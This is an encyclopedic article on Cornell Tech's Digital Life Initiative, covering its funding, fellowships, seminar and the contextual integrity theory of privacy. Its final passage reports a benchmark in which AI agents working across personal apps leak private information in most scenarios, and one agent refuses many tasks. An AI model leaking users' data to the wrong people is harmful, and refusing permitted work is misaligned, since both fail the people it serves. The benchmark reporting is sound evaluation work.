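# The Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech

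## What the Digital Life Initiative is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Digital Life Initiative (DLI) is a research group at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate technology campus on Roosevelt Island in New York City. Its members study ethics, law, politics and quality of life in societies that run on digital technology. Their usual subjects include privacy, unfair discrimination by automated systems and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The group began in 2017, and its founding director, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, still leads it.

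The Digital Life Initiative's (DLI) *Call for Applications* for postdoctoral fellows starting in August 2027 gives its aim as "to analyze the societal tensions arising from existing and emergent digital technologies". Six values inspire the work: justice, democracy, privacy, responsibility, security and freedom. DLI does not rank these values, and they can conflict. For example, a city that puts up cameras to make a street more secure reduces the privacy of everyone who walks down it.

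The wording has barely changed in seven years. The Digital Life Initiative's 2020 *Postdoctoral Fellow* advertisement gives the same founding year, aim and six values as the newer text. The newer text lists "law" instead of "policy" among the things the group studies. Its suggested topics now include AI governance as well as AI ethics, and no longer include civil society.

### Why it sits at Cornell Tech

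New York City wanted the campus mainly to help its economy. In 2011 Cornell, in partnership with the Technion, an Israeli technical university, won a competition held by Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration to create a national technology hub. At the time, the city expected up to 8,000 permanent jobs, hundreds of new companies and more than $23 billion in economic activity over 35 years. These figures come from *Cornell Tech Campus Opens on Roosevelt Island*, a September 2017 press release from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the former mayor's foundation, which had given the campus $100 million.

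Cornell Tech has had companies close by since it began in temporary premises provided by Google. When the island campus opened, one of its buildings, the Bridge, housed businesses alongside Cornell's academics. Its early tenants included the investment firm Two Sigma, Citigroup and the chocolate maker Ferrero. Cornell Tech recently reported that its startup programmes had produced nearly 120 companies since 2012.

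DLI's study of ethics and politics fits Cornell Tech, which presented itself in 2017 as a school concerned with the effects of digital technology on individuals and society. Its law and business students also work on joint projects with its computer scientists. Daniel Huttenlocher, then the dean, told The Wall Street Journal (2017) that students should be thinking about problems such as misuse and privacy breaches while they are designing technologies. He was talking about the Milstein Program, a separate $20 million scheme for undergraduates from Cornell's main campus in Ithaca, but his reasoning applies equally to DLI. For research, DLI advertises a similar benefit to prospective fellows, promising a place where computer scientists, engineers, lawyers and ethicists work close together, so that a philosopher can ask someone who builds systems how they behave.

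### Nissenbaum and the faculty

Nissenbaum earned a first degree in philosophy and mathematics at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa and a doctorate in philosophy at Stanford. She was then a professor of media, culture and communication and of computer science at New York University, according to *Helen Nissenbaum* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. She also directed the university's Information Law Institute, according to 49th Shelf's author profile, *Helen Nissenbaum*. At Cornell Tech she holds a named chair in information science.

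She is best known for contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the social setting it comes from. She sets out the theory in her book *Privacy in Context*. *Obfuscation*, a later book she wrote with Finn Brunton, is about how people who cannot avoid surveillance can resist it by supplying misleading data.

Two free browser tools that she helped to make put this into practice. According to *Helen Nissenbaum*, a profile by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, TrackMeNot protects against profiling based on web searches and AdNauseam against profiling based on ad clicks. TrackMeNot sends decoy queries to search engines, so that a person's real searches are hard to pick out. AdNauseam clicks on ads in the background, so that advertisers can learn little from a person's clicks. Google, which earns most of its revenue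 from advertising, barred AdNauseam from its Chrome store in 2017, the year DLI began.

The 2020 advertisement names four other members of DLI's faculty: the computer scientists Deborah Estrin and Vitaly Shmatikov, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, and Karen Levy, who works in information science. Lefkowitz's *Cornell joins network to expand public interest tech* describes a class Levy teaches on privacy and surveillance. The advertisement adds "and others", so the list was incomplete, and the call for 2027-28 refers only to "affiliated faculty" without naming any.

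For the academic year 2026-27, Nissenbaum is also Microsoft Visiting Professor at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). CITP still describes her as DLI's director in its welcome to the year's visitors. No acting director has come to light, but the evidence is thin. CITP's welcome does not mention one, and DLI's current call for fellows names no director at all. The welcome also does not state who pays for the Princeton post or on what terms, and the title alone is not enough to tell.

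### The money

The only large gift to DLI whose size is known is $2 million from Peggy Koenig, which Nissenbaum announced in DLI's October newsletter (Digital Life Initiative, 2020). Koenig, a Cornell graduate, chaired Abry Partners, a private equity firm that invests in media, communications, and business and information services. She already helped govern the university as a vice-chair of Cornell's Board of Trustees, and she was a member of the Cornell Tech Council.

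Nissenbaum announced that the $2 million gift would support a new Fellowship in Technology Law and Policy, meant to connect DLI's research with law-making by cities, states and the federal government. It would also pay for teaching, with the goal that no student should leave Cornell Tech without formal training in ethical thinking. The plan included regular courses and less usual options such as summer clinics, internships and projects on ethics. She did not state in the announcement how many years the money was to last.

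The same newsletter introduced an Industry Affiliates Program. DLI invited "organizations from any field" to join and support its mission, saying affiliation would signal commitment to ethics, connection with leading experts, and the centrality of research. The notice listed no fee or members. It included no offer to give companies a say in what DLI studies and no rules to prevent this.

DLI's other sources of funding are hard to establish. No budget, list of donors or list of affiliates has come to light, though that does not mean DLI has refused to publish them. It is therefore unclear whether any company joined the programme, or what share of DLI's costs the Koenig gift has met. In its calls for fellows in 2020 and for 2027-28, DLI made renewal of a one-year appointment depend on "available funding" as well as fit. This is weak evidence that DLI lacks a large, secure endowment, since universities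 also include such clauses out of habit.

Nissenbaum's own research has had grants from the National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the MacArthur Foundation, the US health department, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (the Pentagon's research arm) and the National Security Agency, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose list doesn't identify any of this money as DLI income. Some of the funding is much older than DLI. EPIC's profile of her, which dates from before *Privacy in Context* came out in 2009, already mentions the National Science Foundation and the Air Force office. Cornell Tech has also raised money for related projects. Philanthropy New York's *Gift from The Atlantic Philanthropies Launches Cornell Tech’s Public Interest Tech* (2020) describes a $1 million gift to an initiative, separate from DLI, that builds tools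 and research for the public sector.

### Independence from industry

The Digital Life Initiative studies the harms of technology on a campus built to produce technology companies, and it asks companies for support. This raises an obvious worry about its independence. There are two versions of that worry, and each needs different evidence.

One criticism is that companies are buying a good reputation. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI ethics has become financially dependent on the organisations it is supposed to hold to account, and that companies use it to look responsible while carrying on as before. On this view, even honest research can help a company's reputation, because the company is paying for the association. DLI's affiliates programme appears open to this criticism. Its notice listed a commitment to ethics first among the things affiliation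 would signal, and named nothing a company would have to change to send that signal. There is no evidence that any company has used the programme this way.

The other criticism is that money shapes the research itself. Critics here borrow from medicine and public health, where the effects of industry funding have been studied for longer. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, use work from those fields to examine FAccT, a leading academic conference on the fairness and accountability of algorithmic systems. (Young was at Cornell Tech, but that alone does not make the paper DLI work.) The paper focuses on studies that are missing from the record because of ties between companies and academics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, found that Google had sponsored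 FAccT in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two each. According to The New Statesman (2021), the same study found that 58 per cent of surveyed North American AI ethics faculty were "looking to Big Tech for money".

Some researchers in privacy, DLI's main field, have also had financial ties to tech companies. In January 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, held a conference called PrivacyCon to inform its policy with research. The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016) found that 23 of the 41 speakers had financial ties to Google. It also found that 13 of the 19 papers had at least one author with such ties, and that only two papers disclosed them.

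These counts of ties don't show whether the ties had any effect. Nick Feamster of Princeton, who had received over $1.5 million in research support from Google, used his PrivacyCon talk to describe security flaws in a thermostat that Google owned, and reasonably asked why a company buying influence would pay for that. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, answered arguments of this kind by saying that the danger lies less in plain corruption than in half-conscious choices about which topics to take up and how far to push a conclusion. If Ohm is right, neither one critical talk nor a researcher's sincere belief in their own independence proves much. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, makes the related point that ethicists whom firms and governments consult may be unable to tell that the engagement is superficial or manipulative. The trouble with Ohm's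 argument is that it is very hard to refute, because almost any work a funded researcher produces is compatible with it.

There is a case for taking the money, and for staying close to the companies even without it. Serge Egelman, a privacy researcher at Berkeley's International Computer Science Institute, told The Intercept that corporate gifts were partly filling a gap left by shrinking government support, and that Google's grants gave it no control over what he published. Phan and colleagues are critics, but they agree that the gap exists and blame universities and governments for it. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of industry's role in language technology research, cites earlier work by Gulbrandsen and Smeby in which academics with industry funding published more and felt able to take on more novel topics. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What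 are the dangers?* (2022), a post on the blog of Princeton's centre, CITP, raises many of the critics' concerns but adds that refusing company money does not make research ethical. Some of the researchers surveyed for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) wanted limits on corporate influence at the conference, while others hoped it would find a way for the many good researchers in industry to contribute.

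DLI favors working with industry, at least in its publicity. It said in its 2020 newsletter that its scholarship and influence thrive on "strong engagement with industry partners", and that leaders in business and government look to it for guidance on privacy, cybersecurity and AI ethics. The argument is that people who build and sell systems are more likely to act on advice from a group they already deal with. DLI gave no example of a company that had changed course as a result.

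Its members have criticised companies, though. The newsletter that launched the affiliates programme also promoted a talk by Yaël Eisenstat, a DLI visiting fellow and former Facebook employee, who told Facebook's leaders that people were using its tools "exactly as they were designed" to sow hatred and division. Two years earlier, Powles and Nissenbaum had complained in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that academics and businesses were focusing on measurable fairness at the expense of larger questions. They wanted accountability mechanisms outside the companies and the power to stop systems that do too much harm to society, according to cApStAn's summary of the essay, *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*. Nissenbaum signed the essay as DLI's director.

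This counts against the idea that DLI was built to flatter the industry. It is weaker evidence about the effect of company money, because the essay came out before the affiliates programme existed and Eisenstat's talk was already online when DLI announced the programme. A better test would be to examine what DLI publishes about companies that pay it, which would require a list of those companies.

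Some university centres publish rules that make such a check easier. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which took money from Google, stated on its website that it promised no results in return for Google's gifts, avoided lawsuits involving Google, and accepted no corporate funding for its work on network neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). Ohm's simpler proposal was that speakers spend a few seconds at the start of a talk naming the companies that fund their wider research. DLI may well have similar rules for its affiliates, but none has come to light.

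## How the fellowships, the seminar and the teaching work

Researchers join DLI mainly as fellows, for a year or a few years. Some already have a doctorate or a professional degree, while others are PhD students at Cornell who keep working with their advisers.

### The postdoctoral fellowship

The Digital Life Initiative (DLI) is accepting applications for a 2027-28 postdoctoral fellowship that starts on 23 August 2027. The fellowship is open to people who finished a PhD in the past four years, and also to people with law or medical degrees, from almost any relevant field, including computer science, philosophy, media studies and public policy. Applicants send a CV, two pieces of writing, the names of three referees and a letter explaining how their past and proposed work connects with DLI. Anyone still finishing a doctorate also needs a letter from their dissertation chair confirming that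 they will have the degree in time. DLI will review applications from 21 December 2026 until it fills the post.

For 2020, DLI asked applicants for two publications or substantial drafts and did not mention co-authorship. It now strongly encourages them to send at least one piece they wrote alone, and accepts first-authored work from those who have none. This probably makes applying harder for computer scientists, who usually publish in teams, than for philosophers or lawyers.

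The first appointment lasts a year, and DLI expects fellows to live in the New York City area. Besides doing their own research, they contribute to workshops and conferences, write for DLI's publication Critical Reflections, and present their work at the Digital Life Seminar. They may also have to teach. DLI used to describe this as a possible "opportunity" and now calls it a possible "obligation", but it still agrees the details with each fellow.

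DLI has renewed some postdoctoral appointments. The first issue of the Digital Life Initiative's monthly newsletter, *DLI Dispatch* (2020), listed three new postdocs that September, one of them a visitor, and four returning ones. DLI had advertised only two posts for that year, so the number of advertised posts is a poor guide to the size of the group.

The table compares six calls, two of them taken from websites that list funding opportunities. Ogar's *Digital Life Initiative (DLI) Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025-2026* (2024) reproduces one call, and Fundit's *DLI Postdoctoral Fellowships* gives a short version of the next.

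| Start | Posts | Main topics, in order | Interest in contextual integrity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | Algorithmic decisions, discrimination, privacy, AI and ethics, civil society | A plus for one post | Digital Life Initiative |
| 2021 | 1 | As in 2020 | A plus for one post | Digital Life Initiative |
| 2022 | 2, including one in law and policy | As in 2020, for the research post | A plus for the research post | Digital Life Initiative |
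| 2025 | Number not given | Privacy, discrimination, AI ethics and governance | A plus for one post | Ogar |
| 2026 | Number not given | AI ethics and governance, privacy, discrimination | A plus for one post | Fundit |
| 2027 | Number not given | Privacy, discrimination, AI ethics and governance | A plus | Digital Life Initiative |

AI governance (the rules and institutions that control how people build and use AI) first appears in the call for 2025. No calls for 2023 or 2024 have turned up, so DLI may have added it earlier. AI moved to the front of the list for 2026 and back to the end for 2027, so the order probably reveals little about DLI's priorities.

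DLI has kept its preference for people interested in contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, through these changes. The preference brings in new researchers to develop and test the theory, but DLI may hear less from people who think the theory is wrong or unhelpful. In most years DLI limited this risk by applying the preference to only one of several posts. The latest call describes a single fellowship, so the preference now applies to all applicants, though it is still not a requirement.

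### Other ways in

Doctoral fellows are PhD students, often in technical fields, who want to work on the social side of their subject. DLI announced five new fellows in September 2020. Yan Ji and Congzheng Song were computer scientists, advised by Ari Juels and Vitaly Shmatikov. Anthony Poon and Samar Sabie were in information science, advised by Nicola Dell and Tapan Parikh. Amy Zhang worked with Itai Gurvich in operations research, which uses mathematics to improve decisions in complex systems. DLI's postdoctoral advertisement that year listed only one of the five advisers, Shmatikov, among its faculty, so the fellowship seems to have reached students whose research groups had no close tie to DLI.

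These students did not have to give up technical work. The next month, the Digital Life Initiative promoted a paper by Zhang and Gurvich on Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Finding the best choice requires knowing how much each situation is worth in the long run. Zhang and Gurvich proposed estimating this from the average and spread of the possible next steps instead of the full set of probabilities. DLI's summary mentioned no social question. Song and Sabie were each due to give a seminar talk that November, where people from other fields would have heard about their work.

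The initiative still offered doctoral fellowships in 2024, when Maya Mundell, a Cornell researcher, held one, according to her page *Fellowships & Awards*.

Visiting fellows have come from inside and outside universities. Yaël Eisenstat, a former Facebook employee, was a visiting fellow in 2020 and wrote about how to combat voter suppression online. MC Forelle was a visiting fellow who also held a separate Cornell fellowship. In a note attached to *CFA*, the Digital Life Initiative's call for 2020 postdocs, Forelle praised "an energizing, smart, welcoming group". Forelle was speaking from experience, but was also helping to recruit. No open call for visitors has been found, so it is unclear how the initiative chooses them.

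The Technology Law and Policy Fellowship, which the Koenig gift was meant to support, was more practical. Its holder could publish scholarship, but the main job was to lead and explain DLI's responses to questions of law and policy. Cornell University's *DLI Technology Law & Policy Fellowship* (2021) lists tasks including commenting on proposed rules and laws, briefing policymakers and drafting amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court). Nissenbaum and Grimmelmann were to guide the work. At least one of an applicant's two writing samples had to show involvement in American policymaking.

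The first call offered a two-year fellowship with a possible third year. A year later, the Digital Life Initiative (DLI) advertised the same fellowship for one year, renewable if funding allowed. No later call for it has been found, nor has the name of anyone who held the post, and the 2027-28 call does not mention it. DLI may have ended the fellowship or moved its duties to the ordinary postdoc.

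### Where former fellows went

Four of DLI's early postdocs went on to teach at universities:

- **Salomé Viljoen** held her post jointly with New York University's Information Law Institute, which Nissenbaum once directed. She stayed for two years and then took an academic fellowship at Columbia, according to the University of Michigan Law School. She is now an assistant professor at Michigan, where she studies privacy, commercial surveillance and the ways information law shapes inequality, as University of Michigan Law School's *Salomé Viljoen* describes.
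- **Ido Sivan-Sevilla** went to the University of Maryland, whose College of Information profile, *Ido Sivan-Sevilla*, mentions his time at DLI. He later took a joint post in public policy and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to CPDP's *Ido Sivan-Sevilla*, a conference biography.
- **Lee McGuigan** teaches at the University of North Carolina. His book on the origins of advertising technology came out in 2023, according to UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's *Lee McGuigan*.
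- **Jake Goldenfein** was due to join Melbourne Law School in 2020, according to Phenomenal World's *Jake Goldenfein*.

Meg Young instead joined a research institute, Data & Society in New York, where she directs the AI Civics programme, which works on public participation in decisions about AI. She had also been a fellow in the city government's technology office, according to Data & Society's *Program Director, AI Civics*.

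Goldenfein and Young also co-wrote two of the critiques of corporate influence described earlier, *Economies of Virtue* and *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, so their time at DLI at least did not stop them from criticising industry funding.

It is much harder to tell whether DLI helped these careers. Viljoen had already been a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a well-known centre for internet research, and Sivan-Sevilla had been a Fulbright scholar, so both might have found good posts without DLI. These five fellows' later jobs are also easy to trace. Without a full list of past fellows, nobody outside DLI can work out how many left research or struggled to find work. DLI could learn more by comparing its fellows with the candidates it shortlisted but turned down.

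There is somewhat better evidence that DLI draws technical people towards social questions, or at least gives them time to work on them. David Gray Widder, a more recent postdoc, has a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon and had worked at Intel, Microsoft and NASA. Data & Society's *David Gray Widder* describes his subject as how people who create AI systems think about the harms those systems make possible. But here too, he may have chosen DLI because he already had that interest.

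### The Digital Life Seminar

The seminar is DLI's regular series of talks, open to students and guests. In autumn 2020 it met on Wednesdays from noon to 1.15, on Zoom because of the pandemic. A speaker gave a presentation and then took questions. Cornell put recordings online, and DLI published students' critical reviews of the talks.

The programme that term mixed well-known outsiders with DLI's own members. Eisenstat and Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer for victims of abuse, opened it with a debate on who should govern online speech. Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania discussed companies that build profiles of people from their voices. The writer Cory Doctorow spoke about the links between oligarchy, technology and digital rights, and Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, explained how data on people's movements could help cities reopen during the pandemic. Later speakers included Joshua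 Tucker of New York University and Robin Berjon of The New York Times. Five of the ten sessions in DLI's two newsletters from that autumn featured one of its own fellows, so the series also gave junior researchers practice at defending their work.

DLI also publishes commentary and research in Critical Reflections, and Chine Labbé produced a podcast for DLI called Good Code. The size of either outlet's audience is unknown.

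### From a talk to an article

In October 2019, Niva Elkin-Koren, a law professor then at the University of Haifa, spoke at DLI about the AI filters that online platforms use to block or remove posts. Her talk later became a journal article, *Contesting algorithms* (2020), which came out the following July. DLI announced the article in its newsletter.

Elkin-Koren objects that a filter usually serves one goal, such as removing material that infringes copyright, at the expense of other things the public values, including free speech and fair use (the rule in American law that permits some copying for purposes such as teaching). The filters are also opaque and keep changing, so outsiders cannot easily tell what trade-offs a platform has made. When she gave the talk at Harvard two days before her visit to DLI, the Berkman Klein Center's *Contesting Algorithms* included her further argument that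 society has lost a place to debate whether particular speech is legitimate.

She proposes using a second AI system to challenge the first, as described in *Speech Contestation by Design* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2023). When a platform's filter flags a post for removal, the post goes to a public system that judges it by a declared set of values supplied by independent bodies, such as courts or civil society organisations. If the public system agrees with the filter, the platform removes the post. If it disagrees, the platform must wait until someone reviews the case or the two systems resolve it by comparing their scores. Both systems then learn from the result.

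Elkin-Koren and Perel illustrate the problem with Manny Marotta, a history graduate who wrote social media posts as though reporting the news of 100 years earlier. In July 2021 he posted about Hitler becoming leader of the Nazi party. Instagram removed the post automatically and rejected his appeal. A public system that gave weight to historical education might have produced a different result from Instagram's filter. A successful appeal would have restored only Marotta's post, but a record of many such differences could show the public what rule Instagram was applying in practice.

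The proposal leaves platforms free to set their own rules. Elkin-Koren and Perel recognise that a law dictating which speech to allow could be unconstitutional, so they would use legal duties or incentives only to get platforms to run the check. This makes the plan easier to defend in court. But the plan covers only posts that a filter has already flagged, so it does nothing about harmful posts that the filter misses. Choosing the bodies that supply the public system's values would also be contentious. Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest that there could be several public systems, each with different values. That would make the choice less important, but it would probably produce more disagreements for people to review. Letting the systems settle disputes by score would avoid that work, but it would also remove much of the public debate that the plan is supposed to create.

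DLI's seminar was one of several places where Elkin-Koren presented this work. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists talks with the same title in Tilburg and Tel Aviv in May 2019 and in Berlin that August, so she had the central idea months before she came to New York. Questions at DLI may have improved the article, but there is no known record of them. Daniel Griffin of Berkeley is a more promising example of the seminar's influence. He spoke at the seminar and worked with three former DLI members on a study of Google Scholar for Critical Reflections, although they may have known each other before then.

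Elkin-Koren returned to the seminar in November 2022. No seminar programme for 2025 or 2026 was found, but DLI still expects its 2027-28 fellow to present there.

### Teaching

It is unclear how close Cornell Tech has come to Nissenbaum's 2020 goal of training every student in ethics. The available sources include no list of DLI courses and no rule requiring students to take one. Karen Levy's class on privacy and surveillance is one confirmed course taught by a DLI faculty member. A requirement would matter because even a well-taught optional class can miss students who have no interest in ethics.

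Two master's students, Wenyi Chu and Xiaoyu Liang, worked with Sivan-Sevilla and Nissenbaum on a study of web tracking, which DLI presented at the Federal Trade Commission's PrivacyCon in July 2020. The law and policy fellow was also to have the chance to work with students in programmes from computer science to business and financial engineering. These arrangements give a few students close experience of research or policy, but they would have to be much larger to reach everyone on the campus.

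## Privacy as contextual integrity, from web tracking to AI agents

Much of DLI's privacy work is based on contextual integrity. The theory starts from the observation that people often share sensitive information without feeling any loss of privacy. A patient who tells a doctor about her depression wants the doctor to know, but she would be upset if the information turned up somewhere it did not belong. Nissenbaum therefore defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and rejects definitions based on secrecy or on keeping data to a minimum.

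### How the theory works

What counts as appropriate depends on the social setting. Healthcare, education and commerce each have their own roles, purposes and values, and each has informational norms about who may tell what to whom. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, list five parameters that anyone describing a flow has to specify:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
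- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent or because the law requires it.

Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach, as in this invented example.

| What changes | The flow | Does it fit the norms of healthcare? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A patient tells her doctor, in confidence, that she has had depression | Yes |
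| Recipient | The same news goes from the patient to an advertiser | No |
| Sender | The patient's employer tells the doctor | Probably not |
| Subject | The patient tells the doctor about her neighbour's depression | Probably not, though her mother's depression would be ordinary family history |
| Type of information | The patient has to tell the doctor how she votes | No |
| Transmission principle | The patient tells the doctor, who is free to sell the news | No |

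A doctor who sells a patient's diagnosis to an advertiser changes the sender, the recipient and the terms. The type of information stays the same, so a rule based only on type would treat the sale and the consultation alike. Engelmann and Nissenbaum blame this kind of rule for some long-standing abuses. Data brokers have built files on individuals from public records for decades, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI has defended its data collection by calling the data "publicly available". That phrase leaves out who receives the information and on what terms. The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, does better because it specifies the proper recipients of different kinds of health information and limits what they may do with it.

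An information flow that breaks a norm may still be justified. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, calls the theory's attitude "measured conservatism": old norms often reflect hard-won experience, so a breach should cause alarm and prompt scrutiny, but the new practice is justified if it serves the setting's own values and purposes better than the old norm did.

In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) divide this scrutiny into three levels. An assessor considers who gains and who loses from the new flow, then how it affects wider values such as fairness and democracy, and finally whether it serves the purpose of the setting. For example, American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities. A patient may see this as a betrayal of confidence, but it protects other people's health, which is part of the purpose of healthcare. Selling diagnoses to advertisers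 cannot be defended this way, and patients who expected it might hide their symptoms and get worse treatment as a result.

### Following people from health sites to the news

In *Unaccounted Privacy Violation* (2020), DLI researchers Sivan-Sevilla, Chu and colleagues used the theory to study the companies that track people across the web. These trackers place cookies, small files that can hold an identification number, in a visitor's browser. A tracker that reads the same number on a health site and later on a news site can tell that the same browser visited both. The researchers count this as a breach of privacy even if the visitor clicked "accept", because people expect what they read about their health to stay separate from their other browsing.

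An automated browser visited five popular sites in each of three fields (health, education and news) and opened five pages on each site. It did this six times, once for every possible order of the three fields, and erased its cookies between runs. The researchers then looked for trackers that used the same identification number in more than one field. Each run turned up between 153 and 216 trackers, of which between 40 and 69 did this, or about a third on average. (The paper's total of 1,121 trackers adds the six runs together, so it counts many of them several times.)

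The order of the visits seemed to matter. When the browser went straight from health sites to news sites, 69 trackers on the news sites used a number that they also used in another field. When it went from education sites to news sites, 40 did. Each figure comes from a single run, but the other runs showed the same pattern. The three runs with health before news had 64, 69 and 69 such trackers, and the three with news before health had 40, 55 and 57. If order made no difference, the runs with health before news would all have higher counts than the others about one time in twenty.

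However, the result may depend heavily on a few sites. In the first run, 52 of the 57 trackers that worked across fields linked Forbes with WebMD, so a different business magazine or medical site might have given quite different numbers.

The Digital Life Initiative summed up the study by saying that health sites may have fewer trackers than other sites, but more persistent ones. The claim about fewer trackers comes from earlier research. Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues did not publish a count of all the trackers on health sites. Among trackers that worked across fields, health sites had up to 68, almost as many as news sites, while education sites never had more than 11.

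There was probably more tracking than the study found. Trackers can disguise their numbers, swap them with each other or recognise a browser without cookies, and the study did not check for any of this. It also could not show what advertisers did with the links. Tracking is also common on health sites outside the sample of 15. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, reports a study that found third-party tracking on the websites of 98.6% of 3,747 American hospitals. *How Users Consider Web Tracking When Seeking Health Information Online* (Robillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 residents of Canada about how they deal with such tracking.

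Two weeks before the tracking experiment, two DLI postdocs and a colleague at the AI Now Institute argued that people need not give up privacy for governments to trace the contacts of those infected with COVID-19 (Goldenfein, Green and Viljoen, *Privacy Versus Health is a False Trade-off*, 2020). In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (*Privacy Versus Health Is a False Trade-Off*, 2020), they attribute weak privacy and underfunded public health to the same "exploitative logics", which they want dealt with first.

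Contextual integrity supports part of this. Telling a health department whom an infected person met is a different flow of information from telling an advertising company, so a society can allow one and forbid the other. But a shared cause does not remove every conflict. A health department that knows more about people's movements may well trace more infections, and someone still has to decide how much it should know.

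### Can AI infer everything from everything?

AI creates a harder problem for privacy law. The European Union, the United States, Canada and China all give extra protection to some types of data, such as health records. This protection does little good if a company can use AI to work out someone's health from her shopping. Engelmann, a DLI postdoc, and Nissenbaum call the extreme form of this worry "everything from everything". Some people conclude from it that privacy law and theory should give up on types of data altogether, a view the two call "privacy nihilism".

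They reply that many of the most striking inferences are much weaker than they look. They blame "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complicated idea, such as depression, onto data that are easy to get but have little to do with it.

The problems start with data collection, where developers tend to use whatever data they have, even if other data would suit the task better. They also often take shortcuts to get the correct answers they need to train the model. In a 2017 study, Reece and Danforth paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy groups, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours in their Instagram photos. A clinician would treat the questionnaire as one piece of evidence alongside interviews and medical history. Other projects base one guess on another. Olsen and Torresen used a phone's motion sensor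 to infer how its owner was moving, then inferred the owner's mood from the movement, so mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

Finally, developers judge the model by its accuracy, though nobody can say what score would be enough. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a model "works" if it can predict with 72% accuracy whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican from their face. They contrast such models with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It was trained on a database that more than 50,000 biologists had been building since 1971, backed by a well-developed theory of proteins.

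This is a good argument against trusting such models' inferences about people. It is less good as a defence of privacy, because a company can profit from an inference that it cannot explain. A campaign, for example, does not need to know why faces and politics are correlated to use a model that predicts one from the other. Among 1,000 voters, half from each party, random guessing would get about 500 right. A model with 72% accuracy would get about 720 right, though the 280 people it got wrong may also have a complaint.

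Recent evidence does not settle whether AI can infer "everything from everything," and no test of that claim from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts that produced examples but no measurements. An AI agent that often has to read messages aloud could infer that its user has poor eyesight. One that schedules deliveries for a pet owner could reveal when the house is empty. The objection about conceptual overfitting does not apply to these cases, because the clues are relevant to the conclusions. AI probably cannot infer everything from everything, but it can infer enough from ordinary life to weaken laws that rely on types of data.

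Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept this. They would keep the types but have regulators also use the other four parameters, so that a company's duties depend on its role, as those of lawyers and teachers do. If a pharmacy guessed from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant, the rules could let it warn her about a medicine but not tell anyone else. Such rules could work even when nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to infer. They would be hard to enforce inside a single company, where no outsider sees the inference or its use.

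### Testing language models and agents

Contextual integrity has become popular with researchers who test whether language models respect privacy. Shvartzshnaider, of York University in Canada, and Duddu, of the University of Waterloo, think most of them misapply it. Of the nine works they examined, seven specified all five parameters of an information flow, but only one consistently treated privacy as appropriate flow rather than as hiding sensitive data or obeying the law. None checked flows against actual social norms or assessed whether a flow that broke a norm might be justified.

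Most of the nine used laws or people's opinions as a substitute for norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that taking a stranger's photo on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Opinions can also mislead, since patients may dislike the reporting of diseases even though it serves public health. They also found that none of the nine had accounted for a basic weakness of language models, which may change their answers when a tester rewords a question or reorders the options.

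Their standard is demanding. No automated test can determine what a society's norms are or whether they are good, because that takes long discussion among many people. Even Nissenbaum simplified in a 2016 survey with Kirsten Martin, using three parameters to keep the questions readable. But she and Martin openly acknowledged the simplification, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu ask people who build tests for much the same candour.

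The risk is greater with AI agents, which can send the information they have to other people. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026), of TU Darmstadt in Germany, built AgentCIBench, a test for agents that work across someone's personal apps. They filled six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list, with invented data. Each of the 117 scenarios has a task, a recipient, items the agent must pass on and items it must leave out. In 75 scenarios the request is vague, and the risk is that the agent will send everything. In 24 the risk is sending something to the wrong person, and in 18 it is picking up private items stored next to the relevant ones.

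Of the 15 agents tested, 12 leaked something in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%. The table gives five of the results as percentages.

| Agent | Passed on what the task needed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 15.4 | 54.5 |
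| Grok 4.3 | 78.6 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

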